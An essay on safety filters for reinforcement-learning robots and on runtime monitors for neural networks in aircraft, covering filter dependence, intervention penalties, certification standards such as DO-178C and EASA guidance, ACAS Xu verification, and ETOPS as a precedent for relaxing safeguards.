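*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter need not reduce performance, and it also gives the clearest account of why a policy comes to depend on one. It models training as a filtered decision process, in which the filter is part of the environment. When the policy proposes action *a* in state *s*, the filter φ replaces it with φ(*s*, *a*), which the robot executes. The reward and the next state depend on the executed action, so if the filter turns two different proposals into the same action, the learner gets the same experience from both.

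Imagine a robot at the edge of a loading dock with two possible actions, "stop" and "forward". Going forward means falling off. The filter replaces "forward" with "stop", and stopping earns a reward of *r*. If the policy proposes "forward" with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *r* = *r*

The result doesn't depend on *p*, so nothing in training pushes it down. After a million visits to the edge, a robot that always proposes "stop" and a robot that always proposes "forward" both have no falls and the same reward. With the filter off, only the second falls, and it does so on its first visit. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine made the same error in the 1980s, when they trusted software from an earlier model whose hardware interlocks had hidden the software's faults.

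In practice, *p* may well rise during training. A neural network uses the same weights everywhere, and in most places going forward brings the robot closer to its goal. Unless training discourages going forward at the edge, the robot is likely to learn to do it there too. This may be why Yang and colleagues' filter-only policy did worse without its filter than the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, which had at least experienced collisions. Switching the filter off also takes a robot into situations it never met in training, where its behaviour is unpredictable.

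A penalty *c* for each intervention changes the expected reward to *r* − *cp*, which is highest when *p* is zero, so learning now favours "stop". Networks usually set such a probability through an internal score θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the reward then changes with θ at the rate −*cp*(1 − *p*). The size of this rate is a quarter of *c* at *p* = 0.5, but only about a hundredth of *c* at *p* = 0.01. The penalty's effect on learning therefore weakens as unsafe proposals become rare. This is consistent with the 7.3% of failures that remained in the navigation test, though nobody has shown that it caused them.

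The theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. It states that a policy within some margin ε of the best possible reward in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that it runs through the same filter. Suppose the robot's task is to reach the edge of the dock quickly and wait there. "Always forward" is then an optimal policy under the filter, so the theorem applies to it, but without the filter the robot drives off the edge every time.

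The practical advice accompanying the theorem is to train and deploy with the same filter, using the most permissive one available. Matching training to deployment was already a common reason for filtering during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) recommends the practice because the policy then learns on the same filtered system that its makers will evaluate. Evidence is still needed when the filter stays in place, because real filters are imperfect. In the theorem's accompanying experiments, a filter that simulated each move in advance allowed no violations during training, while one that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some.

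### The case for running without the filter

Limited computing power and noisy position estimates are the two practical reasons for leaving the filter out, but the first is weak for filters of this kind. Many barrier filters solve an optimisation problem at every step, but the one in *CBF-RL* needs only the short formula above. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea, with direct formulas for barrier filters and a way to save computation while the same formula applies. Filters that need more computation can also run on small computers. The four-legged robot in *Turning Safety into Competence* ran its policy and a learned filter 50 times a second on a Jetson Nano, a small and inexpensive computer. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025)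 reports 0.20 milliseconds per step for its own filter on a robot arm and 0.64 for a barrier filter.

Sensor noise is a better reason to remove the filter, because an inaccurate distance estimate may cause the filter to allow a dangerous move or block a harmless one. A policy can learn from many noisy examples how much caution is sensible, whereas a simple filter treats each estimate as exact. However, the policy uses the same sensors, and removing the filter does not make them more accurate. In the navigation test with disturbances, the policy succeeded in 99.0% of environments with the filter and 91.7% without it, but the disturbances affected the robot's motion and not its measurements, so the test did not show whether sensor noise justifies removing the filter.

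Stair climbing provides a stronger argument for removing the filter, though Yang and colleagues do not stress it. The barrier function for stairs needs the position of the next riser, which is available in simulation. The real robot climbed without perceiving the terrain, so it could not have computed the filter's condition. The alternatives to removing the filter are to add a sensor or not use the robot on stairs.

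Like *CBF-RL*, the later *HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier function during training, in this case for balance, and only the neural network at deployment. It trains a G1 to walk while carrying heavy loads. Dang and colleagues point out that a runtime filter would require deploying a simplified model of the robot, its gradients and a solver along with the network. This is a fair objection even when the filter needs little computing time, because every extra part needs testing and maintenance. In simulation, the barrier function improved a combined measure of balance by 35.7%, but that figure is for one of two "teacher" policies. The robot runs a third policy that learned by imitating both, so the figure is even less direct evidence about the system in use.

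Most of the other recent work keeps the filter. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) also use a G1 in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*. As in the two-action example, different proposals can produce the same executed command and the same reward under their filter. They therefore penalise corrections, as Yang and colleagues do, but leave the filter on. Their robot completed its reaching task in all ten hardware trials, while an operator had to stop half the trials of a robot that had only continued training under the filter.

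Their reason for keeping it is that obstacles can appear or change after training. Suppose a ball hangs just to the left or right of the path the robot's hand will take. If the policy's inputs don't include the ball, it will make the same movement in both cases, and no penalty can train it to do otherwise. The filter does have this information. Mohnot and colleagues therefore feed the filter's constraints into the policy as well, which helps the two work together, but the policy would lose those inputs if someone removed the filter and its outputs together.

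The robot in *FAITH* (2026) also keeps its filter at deployment, although the filter is a learned approximation and the accompanying proof doesn't guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. *BarrierFormer* (2026) re-implements *CBF-RL* for comparison but keeps the filter active at run time, so its scores for that method provide no evidence about running without the filter.

Keeping a filter that the policy has not learned to work with can make a robot fail at its task more often. In a block-sorting task beside a person, Römer and colleagues found that a barrier filter often pushed the robot arm into positions unlike any in its training data, and the arm completed 43% of its runs. A more suitable filter, which slowed the arm down along its planned path, raised that to 80%. Taken together, the results favour training with a penalty so that the filter seldom has to act, then keeping the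 filter wherever the robot has the sensors to run it. Removing the filter is easier to defend when the robot can do little damage or no workable filter exists.

### Measurements that would support removal

Certifying a learned controller for an aircraft requires more evidence than any of these studies provide. Even a small robot needs, at minimum, a test of the exact policy that will ship, with its filter off. The test has to count safety violations separately from task success, because a policy can complete most of its tasks and still be unsafe. Römer and colleagues tested policies that had learned from human demonstrations without any filter. The policies completed 79% of their tasks with the filter off and 80% with it on, but with it off they were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and no run was safe throughout.

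A filter-off test, which runs a policy trained with the safeguard on its own, is easily confused with training a new policy without the safeguard. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance suffered without runtime assurance, but that result came from new policies trained with both the override and its penalty switched off. It shows what the safeguard contributes to training, not whether a policy trained with the safeguard depends on it afterward. The tournament in *Turning Safety into Competence* doesn't test that dependence either, because its filter-trained policy always played with the filter on.

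Where filter-off tests are too dangerous, the record of interventions is the most useful substitute. If the filter changes nothing during a run, the run would have gone the same way without it. Under the same conditions, therefore,

filter-off failure rate ≤ share of runs with any intervention + share of runs that failed without one

If the filter never intervenes in 1,000 runs and none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate without the filter. When the filter does intervene, the bound is often too pessimistic, because it counts every run with an intervention as a failure, and many interventions prevent nothing serious. It also requires the number of runs with an intervention, which can't be worked out from an average. The penalised docking agents averaged about one intervention per run, but those interventions could have been spread over nearly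 all the runs or concentrated in a few.

A low intervention rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Haroon and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart. The safeguard overrode the policy on 0.04% of steps in normal conditions and on 13.91% when they reduced the cart-pole's mass by 30%. Every run still ended safely because the safeguard intervened. A simulated quadrotor needed no interventions, but they state that this was a property of the policy under the tested conditions and is not guaranteed in others.

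The number of seeds a developer needs depends on the claim. To ship one fixed network, the developer has to test that network thoroughly, and results from other seeds are irrelevant. To claim that a training method prevents dependence, the developer needs many seeds. Ten are too few, because even if all ten agents are independent of the filter, as many as 26% of future agents could still depend on it, at 95% confidence. A developer who retrains the policy, even with the same code and settings, therefore has to repeat the filter-off tests before running the new policy without a filter.

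## Neural networks in aircraft

Testing the exact policy that will ship, with the safety filter off, may be enough to justify removing the filter from a small robot. For an aircraft, such tests are only part of the evidence, because aviation regulators also judge software by how it was developed, and trained networks are hard to assess that way. A monitor avoids much of this difficulty, but only while it is in use.

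### Code that traces to no requirement

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails because it fails at random, but software fails in the same way every time the same conditions arise. Safety assessments therefore don't quantify software reliability, according to *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They rely on development assurance, a process of specification, review and testing strict enough to make a dangerous error unlikely.

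Developers of airborne software usually follow the standard DO-178C, which depends on traceability. Engineers write down what the system has to do, split that into smaller requirements and write code for each one. An inspector can pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. If it serves none, the developers have to justify the line or delete it.

A neural network passes this inspection too easily. Its code is mostly a short loop that multiplies numbers, adds them up and sets negative results to zero, and every line traces to the requirement "run the network". But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the millions, and nobody can say which requirement an individual weight serves. Test coverage measures have the same weakness. For the most critical software, testers have to show that their tests exercised every decision in the code. A few camera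 images could exercise every decision in the loop, but this would show almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway in fog.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. One of the committee's first products, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes how and why the existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The committee has since been drafting a new standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It presented the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

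### What a monitor is worth when failure is catastrophic

The level of development assurance a function needs depends on the worst outcome an error in it could cause. The table lists the levels and the usual limits on how often each kind of failure may happen in a large airliner.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |
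| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

DO-178C sets 62 objectives for level C software and 71 for level A. Level A also requires people independent of the developers to check far more of the work.

Suppose a neural network controls an airliner's pitch during the last seconds of an automatic landing. One wrong command could drive the aircraft into the runway, so the function is at level A. The designers add a monitor that compares every command with a safe range calculated from other sensors. If a command falls outside the range, a simple conventional controller takes over. A crash now requires two errors, a dangerous command from the network and a failure by the monitor to catch it.

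When a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent parts, ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows one part to be at level A and the other no lower than C, or both to be at B. Here the designers put the monitor and the backup at A and the network at C. Level C is enough for the network only if losing it is no worse than a major failure. If a sudden handover ten metres above the runway would itself be hazardous, the network needs level B.

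ARP4754 assigns levels to software, not failure rates, but a calculation with rates illustrates how much the monitor loosens the requirement on the network. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure. If its errors and the monitor's are independent, the monitor can miss one dangerous command in 10,000 and still keep crashes to one in a billion hours. Without the monitor, the network itself would have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, which is 10,000 times stricter. Testing could support the rate of one in 100,000 hours, but not the stricter limit.

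If the designers remove the monitor, the network's required level rises from C back to A, even though its weights have not changed. Years of flights in which the monitor never had to intervene would be good evidence about the network's failure rate, but they would not supply the development evidence that level A requires. Nobody yet has an accepted way to produce that evidence for a trained network.

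A second copy of the same network would not help, because it would make the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about common-cause failures in digital equipment is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use a different design. EASA likewise asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two items' errors are uncorrelated.

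### Runtime assurance as the standards define it

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, turns the simplex design into requirements for aircraft. The 2017 version covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The main controller, which the standard calls the "complex function", can be a neural network.

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, gave NASA's preliminary recommendations on such designs, mainly to inform the FAA. They point out that in the ASTM architecture the monitor receives only trusted inputs, so a camera image that misleads the network cannot mislead the monitor too. Their own recommendations are a list of what the developers have to show:

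- The monitor's specification comes from a safety analysis and from system requirements that experts have validated.
- The developers have identified and dealt with any hazards that the monitor itself adds.
- Conditions that make the main system fail do not also disable the monitor.
- The backup is correct and safe from any state in which it might have to take over.
- The operating domain that the designers assumed matches the one in which the aircraft will fly.

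Most of this evidence is about the monitor and the backup, so it becomes worthless once they are removed. Brat and Pai add that developers who use runtime assurance must still assure the main system. This is consistent with ARP4754, which lowers the network's assurance level but never waives it. An operator who wants to remove the monitor therefore starts with some evidence about the network, but at too low a level. Brat and Pai also recommend that runtime assurance reduce risk measurably, so an operator can fairly argue for removing a monitor whose benefit nobody can measure.

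*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Darren Cofer and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known demonstration of the ASTM architecture with a learned component, a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline and which way it was pointing. Cofer's team surrounded the network with several different monitors and used formal methods to generate the most critical of the trusted components. The system kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. This is good evidence that the architecture can work, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and a demonstration can include only the defects that somebody thought of. Taxiing is also a forgiving test, because an aircraft on the ground can nearly always stop.

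### A filtered network and the military criteria

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked whether a neural network behind a filter could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their filter is of the same family as the barrier filters on robots. The existing criteria assume an argument of this form:

controller verified + vehicle verified → aircraft safe

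With the filter, the argument becomes

a few controller properties verified + filter verified + a simpler set of vehicle properties verified → aircraft safe

Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found that the usual methods of compliance work for all but two. One requires a plan for verifying every function of the system. They conclude that an argument based on the filter can meet this criterion without limitation. The other requires an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazards, and here the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, if the filter only keeps the aircraft clear of other traffic, the argument does not cover the risk that the network will run the aircraft out of fuel.

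The evidence Rowanhill and colleagues list for the filter includes a safety constraint approved by an authority, validated models of the vehicle and of outside disturbances, a checked mathematical derivation, and simulations of corner cases. None of it concerns the network's training. Without the filter, the argument would return to its first form and require complete verification of the network, which they call impractical. They cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of test hours for the traditional approach. Their study presents an argument about an abstract design, and no authority has used that argument to certify an aircraft.

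### The European route

EASA has gone further than other regulators in setting out what evidence a learned component needs. Issue 02 of its concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA has said that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for writing binding rules, also names Issue 02 as the basis for that work.

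An applicant first classifies the system by how much authority people keep over it. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but a person can intervene in every action. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so every system in its scope still has a human supervisor as one of its safeguards.

Next the applicant defines the operating domain, which includes conditions such as weather, lighting, airports and speeds, and how they depend on one another. The training and test data have to cover this domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide it into small boxes and check that each contains enough data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that this is difficult because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of conditions. With ten intervals for each condition, five conditions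 make 100,000 boxes and ten make 10 billion.

The applicant then assesses the severity of failures and assigns levels. For aircraft, EASA will initially accept no learned constituent (the network together with its supporting hardware and software) that contains an item at level A or B. This limit matters more for removal than anything else in the paper. EASA explains that it has little operating experience with its own guidance and that, for the most critical systems, there is still no accepted way to meet some objectives. It promises to revisit the limit as experience grows.

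EASA also forbids designers from lowering the level of one item inside the constituent because of another item inside it. As written, this rule still appears to allow the landing example, because a conventional monitor outside the constituent could lower the network from level A to level C. The alternative in ARP4754, with both parts at level B, is not available. So in Europe a network may be used where it could contribute to a catastrophic failure only if something outside it meets level A in full. Without that component, EASA will not consider the network.

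#### Learning assurance

EASA asks for learning assurance, which is traceability through data and training, in place of traceability to code. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running networks, describes the process as a W made of two joined Vs. The first V covers design and validation. The second covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly, since a network may behave differently after engineers convert it for a small onboard computer. EASA requires developers to use separate data for training, validation and testing, and to measure the performance of both the trained and converted models.

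Unlike ordinary software, the network may also need a failure rate. Where the safety assessment requires numbers, the applicant measures the error on the data it has and adds an allowance for new data, called the generalisation gap:

error in service ≤ measured error + generalisation gap

Estimating the allowance can require a very large number of test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard general-purpose bound, requires *n* = ln(20)/(2ε²) independent test images to show with 95% confidence that the true error exceeds the measured one by no more than ε. For ε = 1 in 100,000, that is 15 billion images. If the network makes no errors on the test images, the rule of three requires only 300,000, but camera networks are rarely error-free.

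A low error rate can mislead because it is measured per image and averaged over all images. A camera that takes ten images a second supplies 36,000 an hour, so a network that misreads one in 100,000 makes a mistake about every three hours. Software that compares successive images can catch isolated mistakes, but it cannot do much if the mistakes all come from one airport with unusual markings, where the network misreads every image. EASA acknowledges that such error rates are averages and asks applicants to find and deal with the parts of the domain where errors cluster.

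#### Two monitors with different fates

EASA's paper provides for two kinds of monitoring. One uses an input monitor to detect conditions outside the operating domain, such as a failed sensor or weather absent from the training data. This monitoring is part of the safety assessment. EASA expects some combination of detection and safe fallback for such inputs, and the minimum requirements an applicant must write down for a learned constituent include domain monitoring. Training evidence cannot replace this monitoring because that evidence covers only the operating domain.

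An output monitor checks what the network produces and hands over to a conventional backup when the output is wrong. EASA calls this sort of protection safety risk mitigation. After completing the rest of the work, the applicant decides whether learning assurance and explainability (showing people why the system produces its outputs) cover enough of the objectives, or whether the remaining risk requires this extra protection. EASA asks the applicant to consider how fully it has met the learning assurance and explainability objectives, any experience in service, the system's degree of autonomy, and how critical its function is.

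EASA allows a neural network's estimates of its own confidence to feed monitoring functions. *GURU* gives the reason not to rely on those estimates alone in place of a separate input monitor. Confidence estimates get worse when the data shift away from the training data, which is when an independent check is most useful.

After approval, the operator must record data that would reveal falling performance or a drift out of the operating domain. The same records could later support an application to remove an output monitor, provided they show what the network would have done without the monitor.

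### The rules in late 2026

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment and its first step from guidance towards rules. The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA describes the proposal as deliberately cautious. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be, forbids safety-related systems to keep learning in operation, and requires monitoring in service. Changes to a model must follow a controlled and documented process, so an airline could not let a network adapt after its monitor was removed.

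Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA (2026), the agency's account of its work for a September 2026 conference, lists the first proposal but neither a second one nor a final decision on the first. It also lists Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was published on 3 June and open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, this draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

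The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324, is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first US ballot and in August 2025 still hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also reports that it was still unpublished on 2 October. Regulators will probably accept the standard as a means of compliance, so a developer who follows it would meet the corresponding rules.

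The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change afterwards. It excludes reinforcement learning, which was used for the walking robots and docking spacecraft in the previous section. A study of what the standard would need to include it is not due until mid-2027. A policy trained with a safety filter therefore has no agreed route to certification under this standard, even with the filter on.

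In the US, the FAA set out its approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and it favours introducing AI in small steps, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set levels or thresholds at which a monitor becomes unnecessary. *GURU*, from November 2026, cites newer EASA documents but still relies on a 2024 document for the FAA's approach.

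### Where an applicant may omit the monitor

None of these texts allows training evidence to replace the monitor when a failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA's concept paper excludes learned constituents at levels A and B. The draft standard has the same limit for aircraft, and SAE International & EUROCAE state that developers cannot use it if the safety analysis requires a higher level than C. ASTM F3269 is a method for building runtime assurance, so an applicant who leaves out the monitor is not using it. The military handbook comes closest to an exception. Its criteria assume a directly verified controller, so in principle a developer could certify an unfiltered network at any severity by verifying it completely, but nobody knows how to verify a complex network completely.

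For failures that are major or less severe, EASA allows an applicant who meets the learning assurance and explainability objectives well enough to conclude that no output monitor is needed. However, EASA also wants "appropriate safety precautions" until experience in service has accumulated, and the first applicants have no such experience. The presentation of the draft standard also mentions no compulsory monitor at these levels. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

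EASA is stricter than the draft standard on air traffic control and other ground systems. Its guidance rules out learned components at the ground equivalent of level C, where the draft would allow them. A developer of such a system could therefore meet the draft standard and still have a product that EASA's guidance excludes.

The cut-off between B and C is reasonable because a developer with a fleet and enough time can test for a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, but testing for one in 10 million would take 30 million hours without a failure. EASA's 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to software tools. A tool may need no qualification if somebody independently verifies all its outputs, but if people rely on the output without checking it, the developer has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

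### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

A proof could in principle cover every input in a region, while testing covers only a sample. The leading example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for many onboard computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft.

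Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are "on" and which are "off", the network is just a set of linear equations, and checking a claim about it is easy. Suppose a toy network with one unit scores the need to turn as 2 × max(0, 10 − *d*), where *d* is the distance to the other aircraft in kilometres. We can prove that the score is at least 10 for all of the infinitely many values of *d* between 0 and 5 by checking two cases. If the unit is on, the score is 20 − 2*d*, which is at least 10 for every *d* up to 5. The unit can be off only if *d* is 10 or more, which is outside the range.

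With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical solver has to rule out most of them without checking them individually. Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how it was used to establish ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and closing. In the original experiments, the solver proved most of what its developers asked it to prove, found inputs that violated some properties, and ran out of time on a few. The counterexamples support using the method, since ordinary testing could easily have missed them.

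Suppose a monitor's only function is to block a "clear of conflict" message when an aircraft is ahead and closing. If a proof shows that the network as installed never sends that message in that situation, the monitor will never act, and removing it takes away no protection. This is the strongest case for removal in aviation, because the evidence comes from before deployment, requires no operating hours, and would hold for catastrophic failures as well as minor ones.

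The case for removing the monitor depends on the proof covering everything the monitor does. Ten properties do not come close to fully specifying safe advice, and each applies to only part of the input space. Most proofs also cover a single decision, while avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions and an aircraft that responds to them as expected. A series of individually reasonable turns could still end in a collision. Proving that the whole series is safe requires a model of both aircraft, and the proof then depends on how accurate that model is.

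The proof also has to apply to the software that runs on the aircraft. Solvers often treat numbers as exact, but onboard computers round them, which can break a property that held by a very small margin. Retraining or compressing the network requires a new proof. These problems can be overcome for a network with 300 units, but Rowanhill and colleagues note that the computation needed for verification still grows exponentially in the worst case.

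For networks that read camera images, the larger problem is deciding what to prove. ACAS Xu has a reference table, and its five inputs have plain physical meanings, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and closing" as limits on those inputs. Nobody can write down which images show a runway. Proofs that the network's answers are stable around known images cover only a tiny fraction of possible images.

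A monitor that checks the sensors is needed even when the proof is perfect. If a faulty sensor reports an aircraft at five kilometres as being at fifty, the network can satisfy every property and still give fatal advice, because the proof does not establish that the network's inputs are correct. Proof could therefore replace only the output monitor on a small network. Under EASA's present limit, it could not do so for the most critical functions. Collision-avoidance software on today's airliners is at level B, and if ACAS Xu needed the same level, its networks would be excluded regardless of what the developers had proved.

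## Four safeguards relaxed before machine learning: airliners, nuclear plants, a radiotherapy machine and a rocket

EASA has promised to revisit its limit on neural networks as experience grows. Aviation regulators have relaxed a safeguard gradually before, though for engines rather than software. For decades, a twin-engine airliner in the US had to stay within an hour's flight of an airport. The FAA extended that limit in steps as engines improved, and some twin-engine airliners may now fly five and a half hours from the nearest airport. More recently, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relaxed a rule about backups for the software that shuts down reactors. The FAA and NRC both published what an applicant has to show. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Ariane 5 rocket decided internally to leave out protections that turned out to be needed.

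### The airport within an hour

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but that engine could also fail before the aircraft lands. Staying near an airport shortens the time in which this can happen. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces this safeguard to 1936, when operators had to show that there were landing fields every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 the limit for aircraft with two or three engines became 60 minutes from an airport, flying on one engine. The agency exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964.

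By the 1980s the rule no longer suited the aircraft. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) acknowledged that the rule dated from the era of piston engines, that jet engines were much more reliable, and that new twins could fly as far as many older aircraft with three or four engines. The first exceptions, in 1977, had allowed 75 minutes over the Caribbean. The limit rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made longer limits possible.

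Each step depends on how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months and over every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. The current thresholds are in the certification rules, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*:

| Longest flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | One shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
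| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

Airlines can measure these rates in ordinary service. Losing both engines is far too rare to measure, but its risk can be roughly calculated from the shutdown rate. If each engine shuts down independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that one of the two stops in any hour of flight is about 2λ, and the chance that the other stops during a diversion of *T* hours is λ*T*. The risk of losing both is therefore about 2λ²*T* per flight hour. At the limits in the table, this is 10 in a billion for 120 minutes, 2.4 in a billion for 180 minutes and 1.1 in a billion for 330 minutes. From 120 to 330 minutes, the permitted time nearly triples, but the risk falls by almost nine-tenths because the allowed shutdown rate is lower and is squared in the formula.

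The calculation is too pessimistic about distance, because it places the aircraft as far as it ever gets from an airport throughout the flight. It also assumes that the engines fail independently, which understates the risk because a mechanic who services both can make the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore requires special procedures for such work.

The usual evidence is a record of at least 250,000 engine-hours in service. An engine with a shutdown rate at the 180-minute limit would shut down about five times in that period. If five shutdowns occurred, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.042 per 1,000 hours, about twice what is allowed, so an approval leaves real doubt about whether the engine meets the limit.

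Airlines gathered this evidence with the safeguard in place, but an engine runs the same way however far away the nearest airport is, so its record under the old limit mostly applies under the new one. For a robot with filter dependence, evidence gathered this way would have a serious weakness. Other parts of the aircraft had implicitly relied on the short limit. For example, a system that holds back a cargo fire for 90 minutes is adequate an hour from an airport but not three hours away. The 1985 guidance therefore required fire protection to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes of holding, an approach and a landing, and called for at least three independent sources of electrical power.

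The FAA assesses the aircraft and the airline separately. Under its earlier guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before flying 180. The FAA thus relaxed the limit in stages, using experience from each stage as evidence for the next.

Approval is also reversible. The agency tracks the shutdown rate of the world fleet, and if the rate rises above the target, it asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then order repairs or withdraw the approval through an airworthiness directive, which is legally binding on operators. If it withdrew approval, airlines would have to return to routes closer to airports, which is expensive but quick. That is possible only while the airports remain available, and a safeguard that is rarely used can decay until nobody can restore it.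 The FAA noted in 2007 that the US military had abandoned long-standing diversion airports in the Pacific and the Aleutians.

Extended flights by twin-engine airliners grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA attributes much of the improvement to the conditions it set for approval. In December 2011 it approved versions of the Boeing 777 to fly up to 330 minutes from a diversion airport, as AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reported.

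### Approving the Boeing 777 before it had a record

Boeing had not waited for 250,000 engine-hours when it introduced the 777. It asked the FAA to approve the aircraft for 180 minutes from its entry into service, when the fleet would have no service record at all. The FAA agreed to make this possible. Its terms, in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), had five parts:

- Boeing had to design the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules required only that the aircraft survive one.
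- It had to remove the causes of shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft.
- One engine of each type had to run through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and one aircraft with each type had to make 1,000 real flights in the manner of an airline.
- Failures in the tests had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on aircraft that already had approval for 180 minutes.
- Boeing had to report problems promptly during development and for at least the fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours.

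The figure of 3,000 came from experience with aircraft the FAA had evaluated before, on which 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 flights.

One commenter disagreed, and wanted to allow 120 minutes at first and 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours in service, or 50,000 if the engine used new technology. Another objected that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes from the start, and that no test programme could demonstrate such reliability statistically. The statistical objection was correct. Even if the 1,000 flights had averaged two hours, the aircraft's two engines would have run for only 4,000 hours between them. Engines that shut down ten times as often as the 180-minute limit allowed would still have a 45% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown.

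The FAA conceded the point but replied that unreliability came mostly from flaws in design or manufacture, which thorough testing can find, and seldom from random failures. That argument holds for some flaws. If a part wears out in every engine after 2,000 flights, testing a single engine on a stand will reveal it. But that test will probably miss a defect that occurs in only one engine out of fifty.

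The 777 did well after its first version entered service in June 1995. None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least its first year, and their worst 12-month shutdown rates were 0.016, 0.018 and 0.021 per 1,000 hours, the last for only one month. But the agency's review, in the Federal Register (2003), lists 24 engine problems that were discovered in service after approval. In one, a bearing failed at cruising altitude and the engine stopped. In August 1996 a crew shut down an engine because someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during an upgrade of the fleet, and the problem recurred six weeks later. If the mechanics had made this mistake on both engines of one aircraft, the second engine would have offered little protection.

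Most of the early failures could have been discovered before approval. When the manufacturers took the 3,000-flight engines apart, they noted worn or damaged parts of the same kinds that later caused shutdowns and diversions. They classed these as minor deviations, and the approval process did not require anyone to investigate how the damage might develop.

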